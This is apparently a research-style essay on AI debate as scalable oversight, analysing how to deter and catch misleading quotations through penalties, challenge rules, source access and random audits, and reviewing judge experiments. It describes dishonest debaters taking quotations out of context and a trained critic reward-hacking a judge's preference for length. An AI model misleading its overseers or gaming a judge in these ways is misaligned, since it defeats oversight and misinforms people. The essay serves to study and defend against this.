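Detecting a misleading quotation requires the opponent to challenge it and the ruler to agree that it is misleading. If four of five rulers must agree, and they condemn 74% of the misleading quotations they review, the opponent must challenge more than 81% of misleading quotations to bring detection above 60%. Random audits could raise the detection rate.

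The threshold is higher when the dishonest debater has a weaker case. If fair quotations give only a 0.05 chance of winning, detection must exceed 90%, because a debater who expects to lose anyway has little to lose by being caught. Training can impose a larger penalty than an ordinary loss. If a win scores 1 point, an ordinary loss 0, and a finding of misleading quotation −1, the required detection rate falls from 60% to 20% in the first case and from 90% to 30% in the second.

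Milder penalties deter less. In the table below, the dishonest debater again starts with a 0.2 chance of winning, which rises to 0.5 if it uses a misleading quotation undetected. The honest debater has a 0.8 chance if there is no finding against it, and a 5% risk of a false finding. A false finding is assumed to reduce that 0.8 chance to 0.5 if the judge only ignores the quotation, and to 0.3 if the debater also loses credibility.

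| Consequence of a finding | Dishonest debater's chance after a finding | Detection rate needed to deter | Honest debater's overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge ignores the quotation | 0.20 | 100% | 0.785 |
| Debater also loses credibility | 0.10 | 75% | 0.775 |
| Debater loses the debate | 0 | 60% | 0.760 |

If the judge only ignores a misleading quotation, that may repair the debate, but debaters still have an incentive to mislead. A debater who is caught ends up no worse off than if they had quoted fairly, so a misleading quotation is always worth trying unless detection is certain.

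In this example, automatic defeat lowers the honest debater's win rate from 80% to 76% when the opponent has no misleading quotation to use. When the opponent has one, the honest debater wins 50% of debates without the penalty and 76% with it, assuming the penalty fully deters misleading quotations. The penalty therefore raises the honest debater's overall win rate if a misleading quotation is available in more than about 13% of debates.

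False findings hurt honest debaters much more if the 5% risk applies to each quotation separately. An honest debater who needs six scattered passages, and whose opponent challenges all of them, has a 26% chance of at least one false finding. Automatic defeat would reduce that debater's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.59. A dishonest debater who relies on one striking sentence faces only one ruling. A designer should therefore limit the number of challenges and set the acceptable rate of false findings for the whole debate.

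### What a failed challenge should cost

If failed challenges carry no penalty, a debater can challenge everything. The NSDA deters this by giving the loss to an accuser whose formal allegation fails. Before protesting, students confirm on a checklist that they understand this rule. The checklist also includes a reminder that they can instead informally ask the judge to disregard the evidence, which is an ordinary argument and doesn't by itself decide the round.

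Under the accuser-loses rule, a successful challenge wins the debate and a failed one loses it. A challenge is therefore worthwhile whenever its chance of success is higher than the challenger's current chance of winning, which gives a debater who is behind more reason to challenge than one who is ahead. For example, a debater with a 20% chance of winning should make a challenge that has a 25% chance of success, but a debater with an 80% chance of winning should not make one that has a 75% chance.

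If the ruling on a challenge decides the debate, an honest debater who is ahead has a reason not to expose a misleading quotation, while a dishonest debater who is losing has a reason to gamble on a baseless challenge. Accurate rulings limit the gambling. If a single ruler wrongly finds 20% of fair quotations misleading, a baseless challenge helps any debater whose chance of winning is below 20%. If four of five independent rulers must agree, the chance that a fair quotation is found misleading falls to 0.7%, and a baseless challenge helps only a debater who is almost certain to lose.

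An honest debater could also lose by making a justified complaint in the wrong category. Suppose the opponent quotes the complete sentence about the north cable out of context, and the honest debater formally alleges distortion. The opponent didn't add or delete any words, so under the NSDA definition the allegation should fail and the honest debater should lose. The accuser-loses rule could therefore punish debaters who rightly object to out-of-context quotation, unless the definition of a violation covers it.

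A small fixed penalty for failed challenges is less severe. For example, a successful challenge could still win the debate, while a failed one would reduce the challenger's chance of winning by 10 percentage points.

| Challenger's current chance of winning | Success rate needed if a failed challenge loses the debate | Success rate needed with a 10-point charge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 11% |
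| 0.5 | 50% | 17% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 33% |

The fixed charge makes it much easier for a debater who is ahead to challenge a misleading quotation. It also encourages more speculative challenges, particularly from a debater who is behind, so failed challenges need a limit of perhaps one or two per debate. In training, the charge can come out of the debater's reward, so that an honest debater's mistaken challenge doesn't affect the verdict.

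Even a failed challenge can hurt the accused debater, who has to find and submit the passages that justify the quotation. Those passages should not count against the debater's quotation allowance, just as context that an opponent demands should not.

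## Giving the judge the full source

A challenge to a misleading quotation succeeds only if someone has found the passage that corrects it. Usually the opponent has to do this, and may miss the passage or not realize that the judge needs it. An access rule lets the judge, or a separate checker, read the source directly, including text that neither debater selected.

### Five forms of access

The judge can have the whole source from the start, have it for a limited time, or use a search tool that returns matching sentences. The judge can also open the source only at a quotation the debaters dispute, or an auditor can open it at quotations picked at random. To compare reading times, suppose the bridge report has 100 pages, each with 25 sentences of 100 characters, and people read 1,200 characters a minute. Reading the whole report then takes about three and a half hours.

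| Form of access | Correction right after the quotation | Correction in an appendix 80 pages later | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole source from the start | Judge sees it | Judge sees it only by reading that far | 3.5 hours |
| Five-minute look | Judge sees it by turning to the quotation | Judge probably misses it | 5 minutes |
| Search | Judge sees it | Judge sees it if the appendix uses the search term | 5 minutes for 20 results |
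| Source opened at a disputed quotation | Judge sees it if the opponent objects | Judge misses it without reading on | 2 minutes a page |
| Random audit of three quotations | Auditor sees it if the audit includes that quotation | Auditor misses it without reading on | 6 minutes for three pages |

The search row assumes that each result comes with one neighboring sentence on each side. Search undoes the debater's selection with relatively little effort. In the earlier calculation, each statement about a corroded cable had a one in ten chance of sounding reassuring. If the report contains twenty such statements, a dishonest debater needs only one reassuring statement, but a search for "north cable" will return all twenty, and on average eighteen will not be reassuring. Search misses a correction that uses different words. For example, a sentence about "rust beneath the paint" matches neither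 "north cable" nor "corrosion". The honest debater can suggest a better search term, but the judge then depends on that debater again.

Opening the source at a disputed quotation resembles context expansion on demand, except that the judge decides how far to read. It takes little time when debaters quote fairly and rarely object. In the second bridge report, though, it has the same weakness as printing the neighboring sentences, because nothing on the page around the quotation shows that it is misleading.

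Access can also help the honest debater directly. A debater whose evidence consists of six scattered sentences can give the judge six page numbers instead of using up a quotation allowance. But a judge reading alone may find a reassuring sentence and misunderstand it. The debaters can't correct a mistake they don't know about, so the judge should have to identify any passage they found themselves and let both debaters respond before the verdict.

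### What judges gained from a brief look

How much a reader learns from a short look at the source depends on the question. Michael and colleagues took their questions from a set chosen so that most people who had 45 seconds with the story answered wrongly and everyone with unlimited time answered correctly. Such questions therefore exist, but we can't infer from this set how common they are, since it includes only questions with this pattern.

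Two experiments from 2022 gave judges limited access to similar stories alongside the debaters' arguments. The first, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022), hired 14 writers to defend right and wrong answers to questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Each writer could use 500 characters of argument and up to three quotations of at most 250 characters. The writers did not reply to each other.

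The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds with the story, enough to read about 1,800 characters, or 6% to 7% of it. Some judges saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw the quotations and the arguments. Clicking on a quotation took the judge to its place in the story, where the judge could read the surrounding text. The researchers had picked wrong answers that had attracted hurried readers, or that careful readers had considered the most tempting, or both. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments for each kind.

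| Who had found the wrong answer tempting | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried and careful readers | 68.0 | 73.3 | 71.7 |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2 | 74.0 | 71.2 |
| Careful readers only | 62.5 | 72.3 | 67.7 |

Quotations raised accuracy in every row, even though half of them supported wrong answers. They probably helped judges find the relevant parts of the story. Adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further.

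The time limit doesn't seem to explain this. Half of the judges who had quotations and arguments finished within 57 seconds, and in a pilot, extending the limit from 60 to 120 seconds made little difference to them. Judges may not use all the access they have. The number of quotations also affected their choices. Among judges who saw the story and quotations, each extra quotation for an answer raised the share choosing it by 2.8 percentage points compared with judges who saw only the story. A dishonest debater could benefit from this even when the judge can look up every quotation. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they distrusted the arguments and ignored them, which gives an honest debater no chance to explain anything to them.

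The second experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments. The researchers recruited 32 judges and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. The judges had up to five minutes to judge after the opening arguments and up to five more after the counter-arguments. They could also abstain. One bonus scheme rewarded abstaining unless they were at least 60% sure, and the other rewarded it unless they were at least 75% sure. These are the results after the second round, in percent.

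| Bonus scheme and material | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% threshold, quotations only | 74.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 |
| 60% threshold, quotations and arguments | 72.2 | 20.7 | 7.1 |
| 75% threshold, quotations only | 66.7 | 13.7 | 19.6 |
| 75% threshold, quotations and arguments | 64.7 | 13.3 | 22.0 |

Parrish and colleagues found no significant effect of the arguments, the second round or the bonus scheme on accuracy when they excluded abstentions. In a sample of the debates, they noticed that writers defending a plainly wrong answer sometimes took facts out of context or lied. They did not record how often judges looked up an out-of-context quotation or changed their minds when they did.

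Neither experiment includes results for judges who had the arguments but no access to the story, so neither measures how much access helps. They show only that the arguments did not help judges who could consult the story and see the quotations.

Michael and colleagues give three reasons why debate did help in their own experiment a year later. Their debates could always continue for another round, so a debater could never be sure that a false claim would go unanswered. Their judges could question the debaters. Their judges also could not see the story, whereas the earlier judges may have learned enough by skimming it to pay little attention to the debaters. Michael and colleagues state that both earlier experiments gave judges 90 seconds, but the second gave five minutes for each judgment, and this longer time strengthens their third reason.

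Later work also supports the third reason more than the other two. Several experiments with model debaters found no benefit from extra rounds, and Khan and colleagues found none from letting the judge ask questions. These results aren't conclusive, because human debaters may make better use of extra rounds and questions than models do. The judges also differed, since those in Michael and colleagues' study were mostly trained debaters.

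### When a model judge reads the whole article

A model can read a long article in seconds, so reading time matters much less when the judge is a model. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared model judges with and without the source. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of Google's strongest models, debated before four judges of varying ability. On three sets of questions about articles, a judge answered alone without the article, alone with it, or after reading a debate in which software verified the quotations.

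All four judges did best when they read the article themselves. Three did better with a debate than with neither article nor debate, but Gemma 7B, the weakest, gained nothing from the debate. Similarly, the model judge in Khan and colleagues' study scored 92.5% with the full story and 75.6% with only the debate. Kenton and colleagues conclude that even a weak model uses the information better when it reads it directly than when debaters filter it.

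These models are now several generations old, but there is little reason to expect the order to reverse, because newer models are better at reading long texts. If the designer trusts a model that can understand the source, that model should read it.

Debate helped much less on tasks with no hidden article, such as mathematics and logic. It gave GPT-3.5 a small advantage over answering alone (p = 0.037) but gave Gemini 1.0 Pro no significant advantage (p = 0.1). When Gemini 1.5 Pro judged debates between copies of itself, it did worse than when it answered alone.

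Kenton and colleagues did not give any judge both the article and the debate, so it remains unknown whether a model judge who has read the source still benefits from hearing two debaters discuss it. Parrish and colleagues came closest to testing this with people, and they found no benefit.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that most positive results for debate come from experiments that deny the judge the reference material. They consider this an artificial obstacle and think such experiments provide little evidence about judges who lack the ability to follow an expert's reasoning. On three sets of expert-level questions, they compared ordinary debate with a procedure in which two models look for the exact point on which they disagree and may change their positions. Judges reached 62.1% accuracy with this procedure and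 49.2% with ordinary debate.

The objection matters less when the judge can't read the source because the documents are too numerous or too sensitive. The proposed alternative also doesn't deal with misleading quotations. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and they acknowledge that a dishonest model would threaten their procedure as much as it threatens debate.

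Part of the procedure would still be useful alongside an access rule. In the second bridge report, the debaters could state that they agree the reassuring sentence is in the report and disagree only about whether a later inspection overrides it. The judge could then open the appendix and skip the other pages. A dishonest debater will try to avoid stating the disagreement this clearly, so the protocol should let the honest debater state it alone if the other refuses.

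### Judges who have the evidence and misuse it

Even a judge with the whole source may not check it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a strong model answers a coding or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge who can see the full problem decides whether the answer is correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's F1 score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and made no difference in the other two.

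The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. The researchers reviewed samples of correct verdicts to see how often judges had worked through the problem themselves. In the three successful pairings, judges did so in 78–100% of cases. In one unsuccessful pairing, the rate fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. In the other, it fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. The judges in these two pairings summarized the critic's objection as if it were testimony and stopped checking the answer.

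The explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings, and the tasks did not involve quotations. But the same behavior would defeat a rule that gives the judge access to the source. If an opponent writes that page 90 reports corrosion, a judge may repeat the claim without opening the page. A designer can test for this by inserting page references that don't support the attached claims and counting how often the judge notices.

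A judge can also read both the quotation and its correction and still weigh one of them wrongly. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, studied a related error in fact-checking. Model judges received a claim with the evidence human annotators had collected. They could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient. Xu counted how often they chose "supports" or "refutes" when the annotators had labeled the evidence as conflicting.

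In one example, the claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about prolonged use of N-95 masks by patients with lung disease. A panel of three models read both parts and answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96.

The panel gave a one-sided verdict on 28 of 150 such claims, or 18.7%. Four newer models, each judging alone, did so on 21.3% to 48.0% of them. The instructions described the "conflicting" label in detail, gave three examples of it and told the models not to turn conflicting evidence into a one-sided verdict. When Xu only named the four labels, the newer models' rates rose to between 59.3% and 64.4%.

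Xu then asked the models, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence was two-sided. The two models that gave usable results answered yes for about two-thirds of the claims they had previously decided one-sidedly, but for fewer than 12% of the claims on which a one-sided verdict had been correct. So these models could often recognize the conflict, but their verdicts did not reflect it.

The rates don't transfer directly to debate, because a debate about the bridge has a correct answer that the judge is supposed to choose, whereas Xu counted any choice as an error. The labels also come from the original dataset, without an independent check. Still, the experiment shows that showing a correction to a model judge doesn't guarantee that the correction affects the verdict.

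A protocol could therefore ask a second copy of the judge, in a fresh conversation, only whether the rest of the source changes what the quotation shows. If so, the judge would have to address the correction before deciding. This can hurt honest debaters, because a judge who learns to look for corrections will find some that aren't there. When Xu asked models to break a claim into parts before giving a verdict, three of the four made fewer one-sided errors, but they also sometimes described one-sided evidence as conflicting.

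People who research a question for themselves can also become more confident in a wrong answer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) asked participants to evaluate answers from GPT-4, which participants knew was usually but not always right. In one of two studies, participants who researched the answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. This happened whether or not the model gave them research guidance.

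Participants in that study started with a reason to trust one side, which debate judges normally don't have. But a judge who has just read a persuasive quotation may be in a similar position, especially if they start by searching for words from the quotation. A search of the bridge report for "no sign of corrosion" will find statements that the cable is sound, while a search for "corrosion" will also find statements that it is corroded.

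The other study, with 192 participants, suggests a partial remedy. Some participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before discussing the question with it. This made them more accurate when the model's own answer was wrong but gave no overall advantage. A debate already supplies arguments for both answers. The protocol could apply the same idea to reading the source by having each debater name one passage that the judge must open before searching freely.

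### Random audits

An auditor who checks only some of the quotations reads less than a judge who checks them all, and debaters who don't know which ones will be checked have a reason to be careful with every quotation. The protocol should select the quotations after both debaters have finished, so that neither can limit misleading quotations to the ones that won't be checked.

Suppose the debaters use ten quotations, two of which mislead, and the auditor checks three at random. The chance that all three are fair is 8/10 for the first, 7/9 for the second and 6/8 for the third. The chance of finding at least one misleading quotation is therefore

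1 − (8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8) = 0.53.

This assumes that the auditor recognizes every misleading quotation they check. The next table also shows the chance if the auditor recognizes each one only 80% of the time, and the chance if only one of the ten quotations is misleading.

| Quotations checked | Two mislead, perfect auditor | Two mislead, 80% auditor | One misleads, perfect auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
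| 1 | 20% | 16% | 10% |
| 3 | 53% | 44% | 30% |
| 5 | 78% | 66% | 50% |
| 7 | 93% | 82% | 70% |
| 10 | 100% | 96% | 100% |

Checking three quotations is not enough to protect a single verdict. Even a perfect auditor has to check seven for a 90% chance of finding at least one of the two misleading quotations, which saves little work compared with checking all ten. A debater who needs only one misleading quotation is even harder to catch. Audits are more useful as a deterrent in training.

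Having several auditors, like having several reviewers rule on a challenge, helps only if they tend to miss different things. If they all read only the page around the quotation, they will all miss a correction in the appendix, no matter how many auditors there are.

The auditor must then choose between many shallow audits and a few deep ones. Checking one page around each of three quotations takes about six minutes per debate. In the same total time, an auditor could read the entire 100-page report in one debate out of 33. After reading it, they can check all ten quotations with little extra work, so a deep audit should select whole debates rather than individual quotations.

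| | Three pages in every debate | Whole report in 3% of debates |
|---|---|---|
| Average reading per debate | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Chance of catching one of two misleading quotations with nearby corrections | 53% | 3% |
| Chance of catching one of two misleading quotations with distant corrections | Close to 0% | 3% |

A 3% chance of detection can still deter a debater in training, but only with a heavy penalty. Recall the dishonest debater who has a 0.2 chance of winning with fair quotations and a 0.5 chance with an undetected misleading one. If a win scores 1 and the auditor's finding costs L points, the misleading quotation is a bad bet at a detection rate of 3% when

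0.97 × 0.5 − 0.03 × L < 0.2,

which means that L must exceed 9.5. An honest debater with a 0.8 chance of winning would lose about 0.015 points per debate on average if the auditor wrongly found against them in 5% of audited debates. That is a small cost, although it falls entirely on a few unlucky debates. A more serious problem may be that a training system sees the penalty so rarely that it needs a great many debates to learn from it.

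Unlike the other rules, deep audits also let the designer estimate how often misleading quotations get through. If auditors read the source in 200 randomly chosen debates and find an uncorrected misleading quotation in 20, the rate is about 10%, give or take 4 percentage points. None of the debate experiments has reported such a figure.

### Sources too long or too confidential to open

Some sources are too long for any human judge. A court file of a thousand pages like those in the bridge report would take about 35 hours to read. Michael and colleagues see debate as promising for such cases, because their debaters settled questions by revealing only 3.5% of a story. That share may not fall as sources grow, and at 3.5%, a thousand-page file would still require 35 pages of quotation. Michael and colleagues also warn that some knowledge rests on patterns across many examples and may not fit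 into a few quotations.

A trusted but less capable model could read the whole file and mark passages that might change what a quotation shows. If the file is too long for one model, several copies can each read a part. They would find the correction in the second bridge report, because it is all in one appendix. They could easily fail with the third report, where the survey's age, the method and the rust-colored water matter only in combination, and no copy would see all three. The copies would have to note even facts that seemed unimportant, and a final reader would have to compare the notes from every part.

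Confidential sources, such as medical records or unpublished designs, pose a different problem because every added passage discloses something. Software can still check a quotation against the source without showing the judge anything else. An auditor with permission to read the source can then report only whether each quotation is misleading. This reveals very little, but the judge has to trust a finding they can't check, and the auditor becomes the obvious target for anyone who wants to influence the verdict. Two auditors who don't see each other's findings would reduce that risk.

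A redacted copy lets the judge read more, but whoever removes the confidential parts may also remove the correction. Suppose the appendix to the bridge report is secret and the main text is not. The dishonest debater can quote the reassuring sentence from the main text, and the honest debater can't answer with the correction because it is in the appendix. The ban on revealing blank pixels had a similar effect in Irving and colleagues' digit experiment. Whoever prepares the redacted copy must therefore look for sentences that the redactions would make misleading, and the protocol should exclude those sentences if their corrections have to stay secret.

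## Combining the rules and testing whether they help

Each rule misses some misleading quotations, so a designer will probably want to use several together. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared quotation rules, alone or together. The closest comparison is still the one by Khan and colleagues, in which experts used quotations, arguments or both. The combined protocol below is therefore untested, and its numbers are only illustrative.

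### An illustrative combined protocol

1. Software checks that every quotation matches the source word for word.
2. Debaters quote whole sentences. Software prints one neighboring sentence on each side, and only the quoted sentences count against the quotation allowance.
3. Before the judge sees a turn, the opponent may demand up to 500 characters of context from anywhere in the source. Each debater has three demands, and gets one back if it moves the judge's confidence at least 10 points toward that debater's answer.
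4. If the debaters still disagree about what a passage shows, the judge may open the source at that page, once per debate.
5. After the verdict, a separate reader rules on any challenged quotation. A finding of misconduct lowers the debater's training reward but leaves the answer unchanged.

The fifth step separates whether the answer is right from whether the quotation is misleading, because a debater can defend the right answer with a misleading quotation. Xu instructed fact-checking models to use the label "conflicting" both for evidence that pointed in two directions and for literally true claims that left out important context. A designer who counts only that label can't tell whether the question was hard or the debater was dishonest.

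A model judge may need to open only one page if it is the right one. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a preprint from the company Hosho, varied how much of a source model judges saw when looking for errors in a text. Judges kept 98% of their recall when they saw only the most relevant 11% of the source instead of all of it. The study did not test debates, and the relevant part was the text nearest the claims under review. A correction in an appendix may use different words, so in the protocol above a debater has to point to it.

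### Running the bridge reports through the protocol

In this example, a judge reads the sentence "The north cable shows no sign of corrosion" as typical of the report and becomes 90% confident that the cable is sound, but the cable is corroded. The table shows how confident this judge would be if the protocol stopped after each step. The 0.90 comes from the earlier calculation, and the other figures are invented.

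| Protocol stops after | Correction follows the quotation | Correction in the appendix | Correction in the appendix, opponent misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One neighbor on each side | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Opponent's demand | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Judge opens the disputed page | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.92 |

In the first report, the neighboring sentence shows that the finding comes from an old survey of painted sections. The opponent then demands the next sentence, which reports corrosion under the paint. The judge's confidence falls by 55 points, so the opponent gets the demand back. Nothing remains in dispute, and the judge has no reason to open the source.

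In the second report, the harmless text around the quotation makes it look slightly more trustworthy. The opponent then points to the passage in the appendix, and the judge's confidence drops to 0.20. The dishonest debater replies that the passage concerns a different cable. The judge opens that page, sees that the passage concerns the north cable, and settles at 0.05.

If the opponent misses the appendix, no one demands context, and the last two steps never happen because there is no disputed page to open and no challenge for the separate reader to decide. Only a random audit or a judge with wider access could then catch the out-of-context quotation.

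Now suppose the cable is sound and the honest debater quotes the same sentence. The dishonest opponent can use three demands to print irrelevant passages, but gets none of the demands back because the passages change nothing. The honest debater loses no quotation allowance, although the judge has to read up to 1,500 extra characters.

The protocol can roughly triple the reading time for a debate, from about three minutes to nine. An average debate in the New York University experiment contained about 3,600 characters. Neighboring sentences would add about 1,950, six demands as many as 3,000, and one page of the bridge report 2,500, for a total of about 11,050 characters.

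### Which rules overlap and which conflict

Testing each rule alone can't show how many misleading quotations the two would correct together. Neighboring sentences and demands both work when the correction is close to the quotation, so they may correct some of the same quotations. Suppose neighboring sentences alone would correct 50% of misleading quotations and demands alone would correct 80%. Together they would still correct only 80% if demands fix every quotation that neighboring sentences fix, 90% if each rule succeeds or fails independently of the other, and 100% if they overlap as little as possible.

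Demands for distant passages overlap with source access because both require a debater to know where the correction is. Access is worth the extra reading time mainly when the debaters dispute what the passage means. If the source is confidential, a demand is better because it discloses less of it.

The misconduct ruling can conflict with the rule that prints neighboring sentences. An honest debater may quote one sentence because the software will print the qualification beside it. If the separate reader assesses that sentence alone, the debater could lose reward for omitting text that the judge saw anyway. The reader should therefore assess the excerpt as the software printed it, before the opponent demands more text. The quotation from the first bridge report is still misleading by that standard, because the judge's confidence falls from 0.60 to 0.05 after seeing the rest.

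A penalty can also discourage an opponent from demanding missing context. If a finding of misconduct benefits the opponent more than correcting the quotation would, the opponent may let the judge be misled and challenge the quotation afterwards. To prevent this, the protocol can penalize the offender without rewarding the challenger, and allow a challenge only from a debater who has already demanded the missing context.

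Adding context can make a judge worse. In the experiments by Kumar and colleagues, placing the true source among ten irrelevant documents lowered judges' recall by 2 to 5 points. A plausible but wrong document of the same length as the source raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. A dishonest debater with unlimited demands could supply both kinds of text. In *limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, the debaters had a description of an invented world that the judge lacked, but the judge could query an "oracle" model. The warning in the title is a reason to test partial access separately before adding it to other rules.

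### A fair comparison

A basic test needs six conditions, all using the same questions. One uses exact match alone, four each add one rule to it (neighboring sentences, demands, source access or the misconduct ruling), and the last combines all the rules. With a larger budget, researchers could also remove one rule at a time from the full combination to see whether each still helps when the others are present.

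A misconduct ruling made after the verdict can't change that verdict. It can affect accuracy only by changing how debaters behave, so a test with debaters who don't respond to the penalty would find no effect.

Reading time should be equal across conditions, since judges might do better just because they read more. The full combination can take nine minutes, which is enough for three ordinary debates on the same question. The combination should therefore have to beat the pooled verdict of three such debates, which is likely to be more accurate than the verdict from a single debate.

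The length of the debaters' own arguments needs the same control. When Khan and colleagues asked models for arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, a GPT-4-Turbo judge rated the longer ones more persuasive. They eventually rejected any argument shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. They also had model judges assess each debate twice, swapping the answers' positions the second time, because the order could change the verdict.

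To avoid running new debates at first, researchers can add context to finished ones and show them to new judges. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to study rhetoric. AI debaters argued over who was guilty in detective stories with known solutions. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to use a tactic such as needless jargon or faulty logic, and left the other side's unchanged. The rewritten side accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others. Across 369 participants, who each judged one debate, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used the tactic.

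A test of quotation rules should give the misleading quotation to the honest debater in some debates and to the dishonest one in others. In both cases, a useful rule will reduce the advantage the quotation gives. If the rule helps only honest debaters who quote misleadingly, it may raise accuracy while rewarding the behavior it was meant to prevent.

Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if the tactic changed the verdict of at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and changed none in the opposite direction. Their 8.6-point figure therefore comes from debates selected because the tactic had already swayed a judge. Researchers who select effective misleading quotations in advance can learn whether a rule counters them, but not how often debaters would find such quotations themselves.

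### Letting debaters adapt to each rule

Finished debates can't show what debaters would do if they knew about the rule. A debater who expects the judge to see only the quoted sentence may pick one that the adjacent sentences contradict. If the rule required showing the adjacent sentences too, the same debater would look for a different quotation.

Khan and colleagues used best-of-16 selection, in which a model picks the most persuasive of 16 candidate arguments. That model should see each candidate as the judge will see it, including any added text, so researchers have to repeat the selection under every rule. Both debaters need to adapt, since the honest one also has to learn when a demand is worthwhile.

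Training can expose problems that this kind of selection misses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve math problems and to criticize its own solutions before a weaker judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critic's answers grew much longer, and it won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but also kept the critic from explaining some points fully.

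A rule that adds text without counting it toward a debater's quotation limit could recreate the problem. Debaters might learn to choose quotations with long neighboring sentences, or to make demands that add a lot of favorable text. Researchers should therefore record judge accuracy throughout training. When Kenton and colleagues trained the solver without a critic, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, so anyone tracking only the reward would have seen steady progress.

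To measure adaptation, researchers can train one set of debaters under exact match and another under the new rule, then judge both under the new rule. Suppose accuracy under exact match is 84%, and the new rule raises it to 91% with the debaters trained under exact match but only to 87% with those trained under the new rule. Adaptation has then removed four points of the seven-point gain, and 87% is the better guide to how the rule would perform in use.

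### Why overall accuracy is not enough

If one debater always has the correct answer and the judge must choose a winner, judge accuracy equals the honest debater's win rate, so reporting both adds no information. The two can differ in other designs, such as the one in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, where the critic may agree with the proposed answer.

An average can also hide harm to honest debaters whose evidence is scattered. In this invented example, each kind of question makes up a third of the test.

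| Where the missing context is | Exact match alone | With a new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Next to the quotation | 80% | 94% |
| In one distant passage | 86% | 86% |
| Scattered through the source | 86% | 78% |
| All questions | 84% | 86% |

The rule raises overall accuracy by two points, but honest debaters lose eight points on the scattered questions. A designer whose real documents look like the third bridge report should reject it. To avoid being misled by the overall figure, researchers can label where the missing context is before any debate begins and report the results for each group separately.

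The direction of the judge's errors matters too. *When does debate help a weak judge* reports macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts. The paper explains that one-sided advice can make judges more likely to agree with whoever proposed the answer, which raw accuracy can hide.

Results can also depend on the judge. Carro and colleagues found that reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = 0.068). Claude's drop could be due to chance, but a rule that helps one judge model may hurt another. A test should include several judge models, and human judges if people will judge the real debates.

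Judges should report their confidence before and after the debate. In one set of Khan and colleagues' debates, human judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and their accuracy on those was 94%. The study's model judges were overconfident, sometimes giving more than 98% confidence to an answer that they reversed when the positions changed. Refunding demands according to such a judge's stated confidence would be unreliable.

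Accuracy is harder to compare when judges can abstain. Suppose judges answer 70% of the questions under one rule and get 90% of those right, while under another rule they answer every question and get 84% right. If they guessed on the remaining 30% under the first rule and were right half the time, their overall accuracy would be 78%. Researchers should report the share of questions answered, or compare both rules at the same share.

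The results also need to include the number of characters the judge read and the rate of misconduct findings against honest debaters. With 490 debates, an observed rate of 5% has a margin of error of about two percentage points.

### Whether the protocol rewards telling the truth

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that judge accuracy is the wrong measure of an oversight method. It describes a hypothetical protocol in which an AI chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. Current models usually choose the correct answer, so this judge would be very accurate, but nothing would stop a model from lying.

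Their alternative is the agent score difference:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false).

p(true) is the probability the judge gives to the correct answer when the AI argues for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge gives to the wrong answer when the AI argues for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6 = 0.29. A positive score means the AI does better by telling the truth.

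The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. They do add up to 1 when identical debaters write their arguments simultaneously, since both probabilities then come from the same transcript. If p(true) is then 0.8, p(false) is 0.2 and the score is 1.39. In this case the metric is just another measure of the judge's confidence in the correct answer.

Misconduct penalties make the metric more useful for quotation rules. A simple extension subtracts a penalty k from a debater's score after each finding. If findings occur in a share d of debates against the dishonest debater and a share h against the honest one, the difference in their average scores becomes

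ASD + k × (d − h).

With k = 0.5, d = 0.30 and h = 0.05, the penalty adds 0.125 to the advantage of telling the truth, even if no verdict changes. If findings against honest debaters are as common as findings against dishonest ones, the penalty adds nothing.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested their metric on 100 grade-school math questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The squared-error version they used runs from −2 to 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, the judge alone 1.24, and consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37. The debaters had no hidden document to quote, so these scores don't show how quotation rules would perform. The researchers call the experiment small and recommend larger ones.

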